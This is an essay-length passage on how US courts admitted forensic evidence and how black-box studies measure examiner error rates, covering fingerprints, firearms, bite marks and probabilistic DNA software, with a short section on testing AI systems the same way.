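When somebody did ask whether a method had been tested, judges often cited earlier rulings. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld the use of bite-mark evidence from the nose of a woman who had been killed. The court accepted that identifying people from bite marks was not an established science. But these marks were unusually deep and clear, and the jurors could look at the dentists' models and photographs for themselves. Courts in other states later cited *Marx* when they admitted bite marks in general, including much poorer ones.

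Following precedent makes sense for questions of law, where courts should treat similar cases alike. But whether teeth leave identifiable marks in skin is a question of fact, and the first court to answer it may have known very little. Goldman's point about followers applies here, so twenty later courts that rely on *Marx* add almost nothing to the evidence if none of them has re-examined the method. Precedent can occasionally help the defendant, however. In *United States v. Iron Cloud* (1999), which Risinger describes, a trial judge had admitted a roadside breath test without a hearing because scientists supposedly recognised it. The appeals court overturned the conviction after finding other reported cases in which the device had proved unreliable.

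Judges also relied on cross-examination to expose weak evidence. Two psychiatrists told a Texas jury that Thomas Barefoot would probably commit more violent crimes, although neither had examined him. When his case reached the Supreme Court as *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court upheld the death sentence because it thought opposing lawyers and experts could show a jury which predictions to believe. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the *Daubert* opinion ten years later, dissented.

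Cross-examination works well against a witness who contradicts himself, but it is less useful against a sincere examiner whose method nobody has tested, because the lawyer has no error rate to cite. Skene adds that the main step in many forensic comparisons is a judgment in the examiner's head, which neither the lawyer nor the jurors can inspect. He thinks well-designed studies do for a method roughly what cross-examination does for an ordinary witness, since they test for weaknesses and report them in terms jurors can use. A judge who admits an untested method and leaves the rest to cross-examination is therefore asking jurors to evaluate it without the information they need.

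Appeals did little to correct this, because appeals courts defer to the trial judge and uphold a conviction despite a mistake if they think the mistake made no difference. In *United States v. Charley* (1999), another of Risinger's cases, a paediatrician testified that children had been sexually abused, instead of only describing how abused children tend to behave. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this without a reliability hearing, but it upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless given the other evidence. Such rulings may be right about the individual defendant, but they give trial judges little reason to act differently next time.

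A defence lawyer who fails to object at trial is in a worse position still, because the appeals court will then usually step in only for an obvious and serious mistake, called plain error. Groscup and her colleagues found 59 appeals decided under this standard, and the expert evidence stood in 55 of them.

Many defendants could not afford to challenge the evidence against them. The side that appealed, nearly always the defendant, had no expert in 66% of Groscup's cases, compared with 19.5% for the other side. In Alabama in 1986, for example, a jury convicted Anthony Ray Hinton of two murders, largely because the state's examiners said that six bullets had come from his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert. The only one he could find at that price was an engineer with one good eye who had trouble using the microscope, and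 the prosecutor ridiculed him in front of the jury. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the lawyer had failed Hinton by not looking up the law on funding. Hinton left prison in 2015, after nearly 30 years, when new tests could not link the bullets to the gun.

Groscup and her colleagues found no significant difference between defendants with public defenders and those with private lawyers. They took this as a sign that fears about public defenders might be unfounded, at least on expert evidence. But many private lawyers cannot pay for a good expert either, and the comparison does not show how either group would have done with the resources of a state laboratory. *Daubert Strategies for the Criminal Defense Bar* advises lawyers that objecting is often worthwhile even when they are nearly certain to lose, partly because it can bring other benefits. The advice is sensible, but following it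 takes time that an overworked lawyer may not have.

Finally, judges treated long use as if it were a test. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana admitted fingerprint evidence partly because opposing lawyers had challenged it in court for about a century. An appeals court agreed the next year. But long use is good evidence of a method's reliability only if its users learn of their mistakes, which forensic examiners rarely do.

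### One judge, two answers

In 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled twice in just over two months on whether fingerprint examiners could testify in *United States v. Llera Plaza*, a drug and murder case.

In January Pollak decided that examiners could show the jury how two fingerprints resembled each other but could not say that they came from the same person. Neither side had called witnesses on the question, and both relied mostly on the transcript of a long hearing in an earlier case. According to Moreno's *Eyes Wide Shut*, the ruling found that the method failed three of the four *Daubert* factors and met only general acceptance. Pollak rejected the argument from *Havvard* that a century of trials amounted to testing. Lawyers question witnesses to win cases, and nobody at a trial knows for certain who left the print.

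The government asked Pollak to reconsider. He held a three-day hearing, and in March he withdrew his first ruling and let the examiners give their conclusions.

Pollak had not received a study showing that the method worked, and he still did not think scientists had tested it in the way *Daubert* described. But the FBI presented the results of its internal proficiency tests, in which its examiners had made almost no mistakes. A former Scotland Yard examiner, testifying for the defence, said the tests were far too easy. Pollak took this criticism seriously, but noted that he had no evidence of FBI examiners making many errors in real cases.

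The larger change was in how he classified the examiners. In January he had judged fingerprint identification as a science and asked what scientists thought of it. By March he had decided that *Kumho Tire* allowed him to treat the examiners as skilled technicians. Moreno notes that he linked his change of mind to the flexibility that case gives judges, who need not apply every factor to every kind of expert. If examiners are technicians, what matters is whether other examiners accept the method, and they had accepted it long ago.

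Both rulings were careful, and an appeals court could probably have upheld either. But the second has a serious weakness, because Pollak accepted the absence of known errors when the prosecution had to show that the method was reliable. The FBI had little chance of discovering such errors in real cases. If Brandon Mayfield had gone on trial two years later, a rule like the January one would have let an examiner show the jury how the two prints resembled each other, but not say that both were Mayfield's.

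### Limits on what examiners may say

Judges had made rulings like Pollak's January one before. Risinger mentions judges who in 1997 and 1999 let handwriting experts point out similarities but not name the writer. After the critical reports of 2009 and 2016, more judges tried this approach. Skene reports that some let fingerprint and firearms examiners describe what two samples had in common, but not say how likely different sources were to produce such similar marks. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a Washington, D.C., judge allowed a firearms examiner to say only that he could not exclude a particular gun.

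These limits address overstatement, which was the main fault in the FBI's hair testimony, but they do not help if the method itself is invalid. Critics also told Skene's readers to expect little from the limits, since jurors who hear an expert list similarities may draw the conclusion themselves. Jurors do not know how often two guns of the same model leave similar scratches, and the examiner may not know either.

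*The Myth of the Reliability Test* examined state court rulings in criminal cases and found that judges had largely ignored the reliability requirements in Rule 702 and the state rules modelled on it. Outside the courts, the US Justice Department let a national commission on forensic science expire in 2017. At its last meeting, the commission had rejected proposals to set stricter standards for examiners' reports and testimony.

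The Supreme Court of Maryland went further in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murdering his housemate after a firearms examiner testified without qualification that bullets from the scene had come from Abruquah's revolver. Maryland had adopted *Daubert* in 2020, and the court read the studies of firearms examiners in detail. It decided by four votes to three that the studies could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with the revolver, but not that the bullets had come from it. The examiner's claim went beyond the data, much as the cancer experts' opinion did in *Joiner*. The court ordered a new trial.

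The dissenters thought the majority had replaced the trial judge's decision with its own. They had a point, since appeals courts are supposed to defer to trial judges on such rulings. But if the Maryland court had deferred, trial judges across the state could have kept admitting the same claim based on the same studies. Whether those studies support firearms identification does not vary from one trial to another, so it makes little sense for each judge to decide this separately.

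### Rulings since the 2023 amendment

The amended Rule 702 took effect in December 2023, and federal appeals courts began to enforce it more firmly in 2025. In *EcoFactor v. Google*, the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages after a jury had awarded $20 million. The plaintiff's expert had said that other companies had agreed to pay a certain royalty rate, but the judges read the contracts and found that they did not support him. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a man's cancer on the weedkiller Roundup but had not properly ruled out obesity as a cause. The court also said the rule contains no presumption in favour of admitting experts.

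Both rulings helped companies defending lawsuits. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but it would be disappointing if civil defendants again gained most from a change that rulemakers made partly because of forensic testimony. The rule cannot help a defendant whose lawyer does not object, and it provides no money to hire experts. It also does not bind state courts, which hear most criminal cases.

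Federal judges do not entirely agree about their role. Petroff (2025), in *The State of Science in the Courtroom*, interviewed seven of them, some retired. One said that judges need only check that both sides have valid arguments and can leave the rest to the jury. Another objected to decisions that leave close questions to the jury, because "that in my view gives up the judge's gatekeeping role." The amendment supports the second judge, since evenly balanced evidence of reliability does not meet the burden of proof.

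Some state courts have become stricter without the federal rule. In November 2025 the Supreme Court of New Jersey barred prosecutors in two cases from using expert testimony that shaking alone had caused a baby's injuries. The court applied *Frye*, the old general acceptance test. Many paediatricians accept the diagnosis, but the court also considered specialists in biomechanics, who study how forces injure the body, and found that they did not generally accept it. *Frye* can therefore be demanding if the judge looks beyond the people who use a method.

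### What exclusion would have cost

Judges had some good reasons to admit these methods. An imperfect method can still provide useful evidence, and excluding it may free a guilty person or deprive an innocent one of evidence that would clear him. Judges also have to decide cases on the evidence available at the time. Skene points out that validation builds up over many studies, with no fixed point at which a method becomes scientifically valid.

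Fingerprints are the best example in the courts' defence. When Pollak ruled, there was very little research on how accurate examiners were. By 2018, perhaps a dozen studies supported the method's basic validity. If every court had excluded fingerprints in 2002, prosecutors would have gone years without evidence that was usually right.

But Pollak could not have known how those studies would turn out. The arguments for fingerprints in 2002 were long use, experienced examiners and earlier rulings, and prosecutors could make the same arguments for bite marks. A judge who admitted both for those reasons would have been wrong about one of them, with no way to tell which. Because courts admitted both so easily, laboratories also had little reason to pay for the studies that would have shown the difference.

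His January ruling would have kept out less evidence than complete exclusion. Jurors could still have seen the prints and heard what they had in common. They would not have heard the examiner's conclusion until somebody measured how often such conclusions were wrong. The FBI, which wanted its examiners to give those conclusions, had the prints and the staff to start measuring.

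## How can the reliability of an unexplained conclusion be measured?

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that if a method rests on judgment nobody can fully spell out, the only way to learn whether it works is to test its answers. The report found little support for bite-mark and hair comparison, but it called an FBI study of fingerprint examiners an excellent example of such testing. Starting in 2009, the FBI's laboratory and Noblis, a nonprofit scientific organisation, gave examiners pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers knew, and counted how often the examiners were right.

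### Two kinds of validity

PCAST separated methods by how much they depend on human judgment. An objective method has steps precise enough for a machine, or a person using little judgment, to carry out. DNA analysis of a sample from one person is an example, and scientists can check each of its steps separately. In a subjective method, the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Fingerprint examiners can point to the features they used, but they have no exact rule that would lead somebody else to the same answer. PCAST therefore treated the examiner's procedure as a black box. Researchers cannot inspect the procedure directly, but they can give examiners problems and mark their answers.

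Long experience cannot replace a test with known answers, because examiners seldom learn the right answer in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the FBI had an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The calculation assumes that any other mistake would have been discovered.

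PCAST also distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. Suppose police find a smudged, partial fingerprint on a window, and an examiner says it is the defendant's. Foundational validity depends on whether researchers have tested examiners on smudged, partial prints and measured how often they are wrong. A study of clean, complete prints would not be enough.

Validity as applied is about whether this examiner used the method reliably on this print. PCAST would ask how well she has done in proficiency tests, and whether she recorded the features of the window print before she saw the defendant's. She should also disclose what else she knew about the case, and show that the window print is about as clear as those in the studies. In court she should give the error rates from those studies and claim no more certainty than they support.

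A conclusion can lack either kind of validity. DNA analysis of a single person's sample has foundational validity, but the result is worthless if the laboratory swapped two tubes. PCAST thought such human and technical failures might be hundreds of times more common than chance matches between two people's DNA. It intended the two kinds of validity to match Rule 702's requirements that an expert use reliable methods and apply them reliably.

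### Testing fingerprint examiners

In a black-box study, many examiners compare pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, without knowing which are which. They answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive" for each pair. Identifying two samples from different sources is a false positive, and excluding two samples from the same source is a false negative. PCAST wanted researchers to set their analysis plan in advance, share their data and have no stake in the result. It also wanted more than one group to obtain similar results.

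The FBI study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), tested 169 examiners. It used 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same source and 224 from different sources, and each examiner saw about 100 pairs. To make the different-source pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million prints and chose close matches from other people, much as the computer did when it picked out Brandon Mayfield.

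The examiners made six false identifications, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 0.17% excluding inconclusive answers, as PCAST did. False negatives were much more common, at 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Examiners were evidently far more careful to avoid identifying the wrong person than to avoid excluding the right one. This is better for an innocent suspect, but wrongly excluding the culprit may send the police after somebody else.

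Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later for *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), giving each examiner 25 pairs they had already compared. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. When they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive". According to PCAST, examiners were given four of their own false identifications again and repeated none of them. They repeated about 30% of their false exclusions.

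A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police department found a much higher false-positive rate of 4.2%, or 42 of 995 conclusive answers. The researchers suspected that 35 of these were clerical errors, such as writing an answer in the wrong place. Without them the rate would be 0.7%. PCAST refused to subtract them, because researchers who may remove errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. An uncaught clerical error in a real case can also send the wrong person to prison. PCAST concluded from the two studies that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity. It also concluded that jurors should hear that the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other.

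The newest large study used the FBI's current database, which is bigger and so returns closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, analysed 14,224 answers from 156 examiners:

| Examiner's answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false positives) |
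| Exclusion | 4.2% (false negatives) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print too poor to use | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the larger database had led to more false identifications. One examiner made most of the false identifications, so the overall 0.2% error rate is too low for that examiner and too high for a typical colleague. A defendant needs to know how error-prone the examiner in their own case is, and only testing that examiner can show this.

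The study also bears on whether a second examiner would catch the mistakes. The US Justice Department had suggested to PCAST that the error rates of two examiners could be multiplied. If each makes a false identification once in 600 comparisons, both would make the same one only once in 360,000. PCAST objected that some pairs of prints are difficult for everybody, so the errors may not be independent. In the 2025 study, no two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of the false exclusions were made by more than one examiner. The examiners in the study also worked separately, whereas the colleagues who checked the Mayfield print knew the first examiner's conclusion.

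### Testing firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Before 2014, they had run many tests of their own with almost no errors, but the design of most of these tests made the task easier.

In four studies that PCAST reviewed, examiners had to match bullets or cartridge cases from a few guns to known samples from the same guns. The right gun was always among the choices, so an examiner could get a perfect score by choosing the closest one each time, even if the marks would not have justified an identification in a real case, where the right gun may not be among the choices. Each answer also narrowed down the others, and the director of the US Defense Forensic Science Center compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle. Examiners gave 10,230 answers in these studies, and only two were false positives.

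His centre helped pay the Ames Laboratory, a government research laboratory in Iowa with no ties to law enforcement, to run a better test. The Ames researchers collected cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of the same model and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems. Each problem had one questioned case and three from a known gun. The questioned case came from the known gun in five of the problems and from a different gun in the other ten, but the examiners did not know this.

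Firearms examiners gave 2,178 answers when comparing samples from different guns, of which 1,421 were exclusions, 735 were inconclusive and 22 were false identifications. The false-positive rate was 1.5% of the conclusive answers, nearly 80 times the rate in studies where the matching gun was always among the options. PCAST tabulated only the results for different guns because false positives can lead directly to wrongful convictions. It concluded that firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity because nobody had repeated the study. It left admissibility to the courts, and some judges have since limited what firearms examiners may say.

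### What counts as an error?

A third of the Ames answers about different guns were inconclusive, and the error rate depends on what one does with them. Suppose that examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources and report 10 false matches, 490 exclusions and 500 inconclusive results. There are three ways to calculate the error rate:

- Divide the 10 false matches by all 1,000 answers, which gives 1%.
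- Leave out the inconclusive answers and divide by the remaining 500, which gives 2%.
- Count an inconclusive answer as an error too, since the samples did come from different sources and the examiner failed to say so. There are then 510 errors in 1,000 answers, or 51%.

The same three calculations give very different results for the real studies:

| Study | Inconclusives count as non-errors | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives count as errors |
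|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11% |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade (2014) | 3.0% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Fingerprints, Hicklin and colleagues (2025) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Firearms, Ames (2014) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |

(The 2011 and 2025 figures leave out prints that the examiners considered too poor to use.)

PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive one. It gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. The method's error rate would be 1% if inconclusive answers were counted, although every definite answer was wrong. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, also objected to counting inconclusive answers in a study of 86 handwriting examiners, whose false-positive rate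 rises from 3.1% to 3.6% without them. He also criticized the study for counting only definite wrong answers as errors, although examiners could say that somebody had "probably" written a sample.

Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems too harsh. Some prints are so smudged that no careful examiner would give a definite answer, and a method that forced one would be worse. But leaving inconclusive answers out can make the error rate look too low. An examiner who knows she is being tested can answer "inconclusive" whenever she has doubts, but might be bolder in a real case with a detective waiting. If examiners would have given a definite answer on 100 of the 500 inconclusive pairs, and 10 of those answers would have been false matches, the error rate among definite answers would be 20 in 600, or 3.3%, instead of 2%. An inconclusive answer can also harm an innocent suspect, because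 an exclusion might have cleared him.

A court would learn more from the full set of counts than from any single percentage. Those counts would include how often the examiner in the case answers "inconclusive" in her ordinary work.

### How likely is a reported match to be right?

Even when the false-positive rate is undisputed, the jury cannot use it alone to work out how likely it is that the defendant left the print. That probability also depends on how likely the defendant was to be the source before anyone compared the prints. Treating the rate as the chance that someone else left the print is the inversion fallacy again.

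If examiners have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a false-negative rate of 7.5%, and we assume for now that they always give a definite answer, they report a match for 92.5% of same-source pairs and 0.1% of different-source pairs. A reported match therefore multiplies the odds of a common source by 925. If the odds were even beforehand, they become 925 to 1, and the match is about 99.9% likely to be right.

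Now suppose that only one pair in 1,000 has a common source, perhaps because the police are comparing a print with those of everyone who works in a large building. Among a million such pairs, 1,000 have a common source and the examiners correctly match 925 of them. The other 999,000 pairs produce 999 false matches. Only 925 of the 1,924 reported matches, about 48%, are right.

The next table repeats the calculation with the higher false-positive rates from the Ames and Miami-Dade studies, keeping the false-negative rate at 7.5% throughout:

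| False-positive rate | Common source in 1 pair in 2 | In 1 pair in 10 | In 1 pair in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 48% |
| 1.5% | 98% | 87% | 6% |
| 4.2% | 96% | 71% | 2% |

Examiners do not always give a definite answer. In the 2025 study they identified only 62.6% of same-source pairs and wrongly matched 0.2% of different-source pairs, so a match multiplied the odds of a common source by about 313. A match is still 99.7% likely to be right if half the pairs compared have a common source, but only about 24% likely if one pair in 1,000 does.

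People can also make the opposite mistake and treat the share of reported matches that are right as a measure of the method. In 2002, FBI researchers reported DNA tests on hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable in real cases, and 11% turned out to come from different people. The remaining 89% partly reflects the fact that police do not choose suspects at random. If, say, 80% of the hairs that examiners compared came from the suspect, the odds of a common source were already 4 to 1 before the comparison. A match raised them to about 8 to 1, so the microscopic comparison only doubled the odds.

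This arithmetic is hard to use in a trial, because jurors may disagree widely about the starting odds, and PCAST doubted that many jurors would understand how those odds affect the result. Some commentators would therefore tell jurors only the error rates. Jurors need the error rate to weigh a match against the other evidence. For example, if they hear that a test gives a false match once in 100 times, and that two witnesses saw the defendant 1,000 miles away, they can work out that this may be one of the false matches.

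### When a study finds no errors

A study that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. A method that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 of 100 independent tests right (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. If there are no errors in *n* tests, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level scientists conventionally use. That limit is about 0.3% for 1,000 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. The approximation is a little too high for very small studies, giving 30% for ten tests when the exact figure is 26%.

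In a 2005 FBI study, examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases from nine pistols and made no false identifications in 704 comparisons of samples from different guns. By this rule, the error rate should be below about 0.4%. But 97% of the answers were inconclusive, and the 18 definite ones were all about cartridge cases. With 18 tests, the limit rises to about 15%, and the study gives no limit for bullets. Even 15% is too low, because the comparisons were not independent. The examiners were sorting small sets of samples, so one answer could reveal another.

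### Are the tests realistic?

PCAST's critics defended training and experience as evidence that a method works, and also disputed PCAST's reading of the research. The Justice Department said that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies. PCAST invited critics to send such studies and considered more than 400 papers that they cited, according to an addendum to its report (PCAST, 2017). The Justice Department eventually replied that it had nothing to add. Nobody had proposed another way to establish that a subjective method is valid.

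One group of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science with medicine, where doctors often act on experience without good studies. PCAST replied that patients consent to treatment meant to benefit them, and that no rule like Rule 702 requires doctors to use reliable methods. This is a fair point about courts, but it does not show that a doctor's hunches are more accurate than an examiner's.

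Other critics accept that testing is necessary but doubt that the studies reflect ordinary work. Most of their objections are reasons to think the measured error rates are too low.

The examiners are volunteers, for instance, and good examiners may be more willing to take part. The 2025 study recruited through an open call, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023). This could matter a great deal, because a few examiners make most of the false identifications. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22. If those five had not taken part, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.14% instead of 1.5%. Laboratories could solve this problem by testing all their examiners.

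Some volunteers also leave problems unanswered, and if they skip the hard ones, the error rate will look too low. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that some examiners in the Hicklin study did not finish, and about 9% of the planned answers are missing. But the examiners could not skip a pair or change the order, so they could avoid a difficult print only by stopping altogether.

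The samples may also be too easy. Laboratories use proficiency tests to check their own examiners, and the president of the main American company that sells these tests has said that the forensic community prefers easy ones. The two FBI fingerprint studies avoided this problem by choosing close lookalikes from a database. Their samples may even have been harder than much routine work, in which case the overall error rate would be too high for a clear print and still too low for a very poor one. PCAST's remedy was to report separate error rates for prints of different quality.

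Finally, the examiners knew they were in a study. People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, and PCAST warned that error rates in real cases might be higher. The best solution is to slip test samples into ordinary work, as the US Transportation Security Administration does when it sends luggage containing hidden weapons through its own checkpoints. CSAFE describes a trial of this kind with fingerprint examiners, who made no false positives and two false negatives in searches where the computer had returned the right person. This suggests that the low error rates in the open studies are not just an effect of being watched, although the limit of 3/*n* applies here too. Few laboratories run such tests routinely. Skene explains that a fake case is hard to disguise because the paperwork often tells examiners about the crime and the police force involved, and they may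 talk to the investigators.

Fingerprint specialists also worried that black-box studies would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their conclusions. PCAST partly agreed. It thought the money would be better spent on developing an objective replacement once a method had passed such tests. But it wanted black-box studies first for any subjective method that had not been properly tested, unless the field abandoned it. That order seems right, because an account of how examiners think is of little use to a court that does not know how often they are wrong.

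### Testing an AI system the same way

PCAST thought that objective methods were often easier to validate because researchers can check each step. An AI system that compares fingerprints or reads X-rays may look like such a method, since it doesn't rely on an examiner's judgment, but this doesn't help much if the system is opaque. A neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, may perform exactly the same calculation every time, but a radiologist still cannot inspect those values and say which are mistaken. She needs to know how often its answers are right, and measuring that raises most of the same problems as the forensic studies.

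The test cases have to resemble the cases in which people will use the system. Developers who test it on clear scans from one hospital learn little about how it will perform on blurred scans from another. They also have to keep the test cases out of its training data, or it may do well only because it learned the answers during training. Researchers who test fingerprint examiners face a milder version of this problem, since they have to make sure that the examiners cannot find out the answers.

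Inconclusive answers cause the same dispute. A developer can lower a system's error rate by letting it decline difficult cases, so a doctor needs to know how many it declined. How common the cancer is among the patients matters just as much. If one patient in 1,000 has the cancer, and a system misses 7.5% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of healthy people, fewer than half of its alarms will be right. A system that makes no mistakes on 300 scans could still have an error rate of 1%, or higher if many of the scans come from the same few patients.

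With AI, the volunteer problem becomes one of selective reporting. A company can test several versions of a system and publish results only for the best, or test on several sets of cases and report only the most favorable results. PCAST's demand for independent researchers and a plan fixed in advance applies unchanged.

Awareness of being tested is less of a concern with a simple image classifier, which cannot decide to take more care during a test. It may be a concern with a system that responds to written instructions, if the test questions look different from real requests. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing test cases into ordinary use, which is usually easier with software than in a crime laboratory.

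AI systems have one clear advantage in such tests. If everybody uses the same version of a system, researchers can test exactly what people will rely on, whereas the average for 218 firearms examiners is a poor guide to the reliability of the one who testifies. The disadvantage is that every copy makes the same mistakes. Running the system a second time may only repeat the first answer, so it cannot replace a second examiner who works independently. The results also apply only to the version tested, and an update can change how the system behaves without its users noticing.

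## What did courts do when the expert was a computer program?

Courts had to decide how far to trust software long before they were offered conclusions from modern AI. They have argued most about programs that interpret DNA. Reviewers of forensic science trusted DNA analysis more than any other method, at least for a sample from one person. But police also swab guns and door handles that several people have touched, and an analyst often cannot tell whose DNA is in the mixture, or even how many people contributed.

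Probabilistic genotyping software computes how strongly a DNA mixture supports one account of its contributors over another. Two of the leading programs are TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from New Zealand. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites STRmix's creator as saying that the program has featured in more than 220,000 cases worldwide.

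### What the software computes

Laboratories compare DNA at a fixed set of places called loci. At each locus a person has two genetic variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Analysts label alleles by length. A sample from one person therefore shows at most two alleles at a locus. If a sample shows three, at least two people probably contributed to it.

Suppose a swab from a gun contains DNA from two people and shows alleles 10, 12 and 15 at one locus. One of the two is the gun's owner, who has a 10 and a 12, so the 15 came from the other person. The suspect has a 12 and a 15, which fits. But someone with a 10 and a 15, or with two 15s, would fit too. If 20% of the alleles in the population are 10s, 30% are 12s and 10% are 15s, then about 11% of people fit.

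The likelihood ratio compares how probable the laboratory's result is under two explanations. If the suspect was the second contributor, the laboratory was certain to see these three alleles. If the second contributor was an unknown, unrelated person, the chance was 11%. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.11, or about 9. Alleles at different loci are roughly independent, so the ratios can be multiplied. Three loci like this one give a ratio of about 750, and ten give nearly 4 billion.

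An analyst can do this sum without special software. It gets harder when the sample contains very little DNA, because an allele may fail to show up (drop-out) or a stray one may appear through contamination (drop-in). Suppose now that the suspect has a 15 and a 16, and the swab shows no 16. A strict analyst would exclude him. Probabilistic software allows for the possibility that his 16 dropped out, and the result depends on how often it assumes this happens:

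| Assumed chance that an allele drops out | Chance of this result if the suspect contributed | Chance if an unknown person did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 16% | 10.2% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 7.8% | 3.2 |

The table assumes that the owner's alleles always appear, that there is no drop-in, and that the second person's two alleles drop out independently. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect, so the same swab counts in his favour at a drop-out rate of 5% and against him at 50%, even though neither calculation contains a programming mistake.

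Real programs handle many such uncertainties at once. In *People v Wakefield* (2015), a New York trial court explained that TrueAllele evaluates the possible pairs of alleles for each contributor at every locus, while allowing for each person's share of the mixture, damage to the DNA and false signals from the copying process. It samples combinations at random to estimate how probable each one is, a calculation nobody could repeat by hand.

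The ratio is also easy to misread. Like a reported fingerprint match, it multiplies the odds that the suspect contributed, and those odds still depend on the other evidence. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an otherwise careful opinion about the same software, the New Jersey Appellate Division committed the inversion fallacy by describing the ratio as comparing the probability that the suspect contributed with the probability that somebody else did.

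### One fingernail and two programs

In October 2011, somebody strangled twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in his home in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother and had briefly lived with them. They collected dozens of DNA samples, and the laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare with his DNA except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which held a mixture with too little information to include or exclude him.

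The state police laboratory had Cybergenetics run the data through TrueAllele. The trial judge later called the result inconclusive. In *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), the company makes the stronger claim that the full data showed Hillary's DNA was not there.

After a grand jury indicted Hillary in 2014, the prosecution had the same data sent to the New Zealand institute that ran STRmix. John Buckleton, one of the program's developers, did the analysis, and this time prosecutors got a result they wanted to use at trial. In the first email to him, the district attorney had written that the mixture appeared consistent with the defendant and that there was no other physical evidence. Buckleton therefore knew which result the prosecution hoped for, as the second fingerprint examiner did in the Mayfield case. Such an email can influence the person who chooses the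 program's settings, though not the program itself.

STRmix needs six values specific to the laboratory that processed the sample. A laboratory finds them through internal validation, testing the program on its own equipment with samples from known contributors. The state police had never done this for STRmix, so Buckleton took values from other sources that he considered reliable. He assumed a drop-in rate of zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. He admitted that using values from elsewhere was only the next best practice, but said he expected the program to tolerate slight inaccuracies.

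In *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (2016), the trial judge, Catena, found that scientists generally accepted STRmix, so it passed the *Frye* test. He still excluded its results because, without internal validation, the prosecution could not show that Buckleton had used the program properly on this sample. In PCAST's terms, STRmix had foundational validity but lacked validity as applied.

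Prosecutors had also asked Buckleton for a simpler statistic, the random match probability. Catena excluded that too, after Buckleton testified that it was unfair to Hillary. Hillary had some alleles that did not appear in the mixture, and the simpler statistic could not count them in his favour.

Catena acquitted Hillary in September 2016. He had excluded the evidence for a reason other than the programs' disagreement, and the acquittal does not show which program was closer to the truth. In *STRmix v. Buckleton* (2016), Mark Perlin called the STRmix analysis a misinterpretation, but he had developed TrueAllele, the competing program. Nobody knows whose DNA was under the fingernails. A court that had seen results from only one program would have had less reason to suspect that the answer depended on the choice of software.

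### How judges ruled on TrueAllele's code

Defence lawyers have often asked for a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, report that courts have held admissibility hearings on TrueAllele in more than fifty criminal proceedings. They found 24 cases in which the parties fought over access to the code:

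| Legal standard | Judge refused access | Judge ordered access |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (state courts) | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's standard, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's mixed standard | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert* (state courts) | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert* (federal courts) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 3 |

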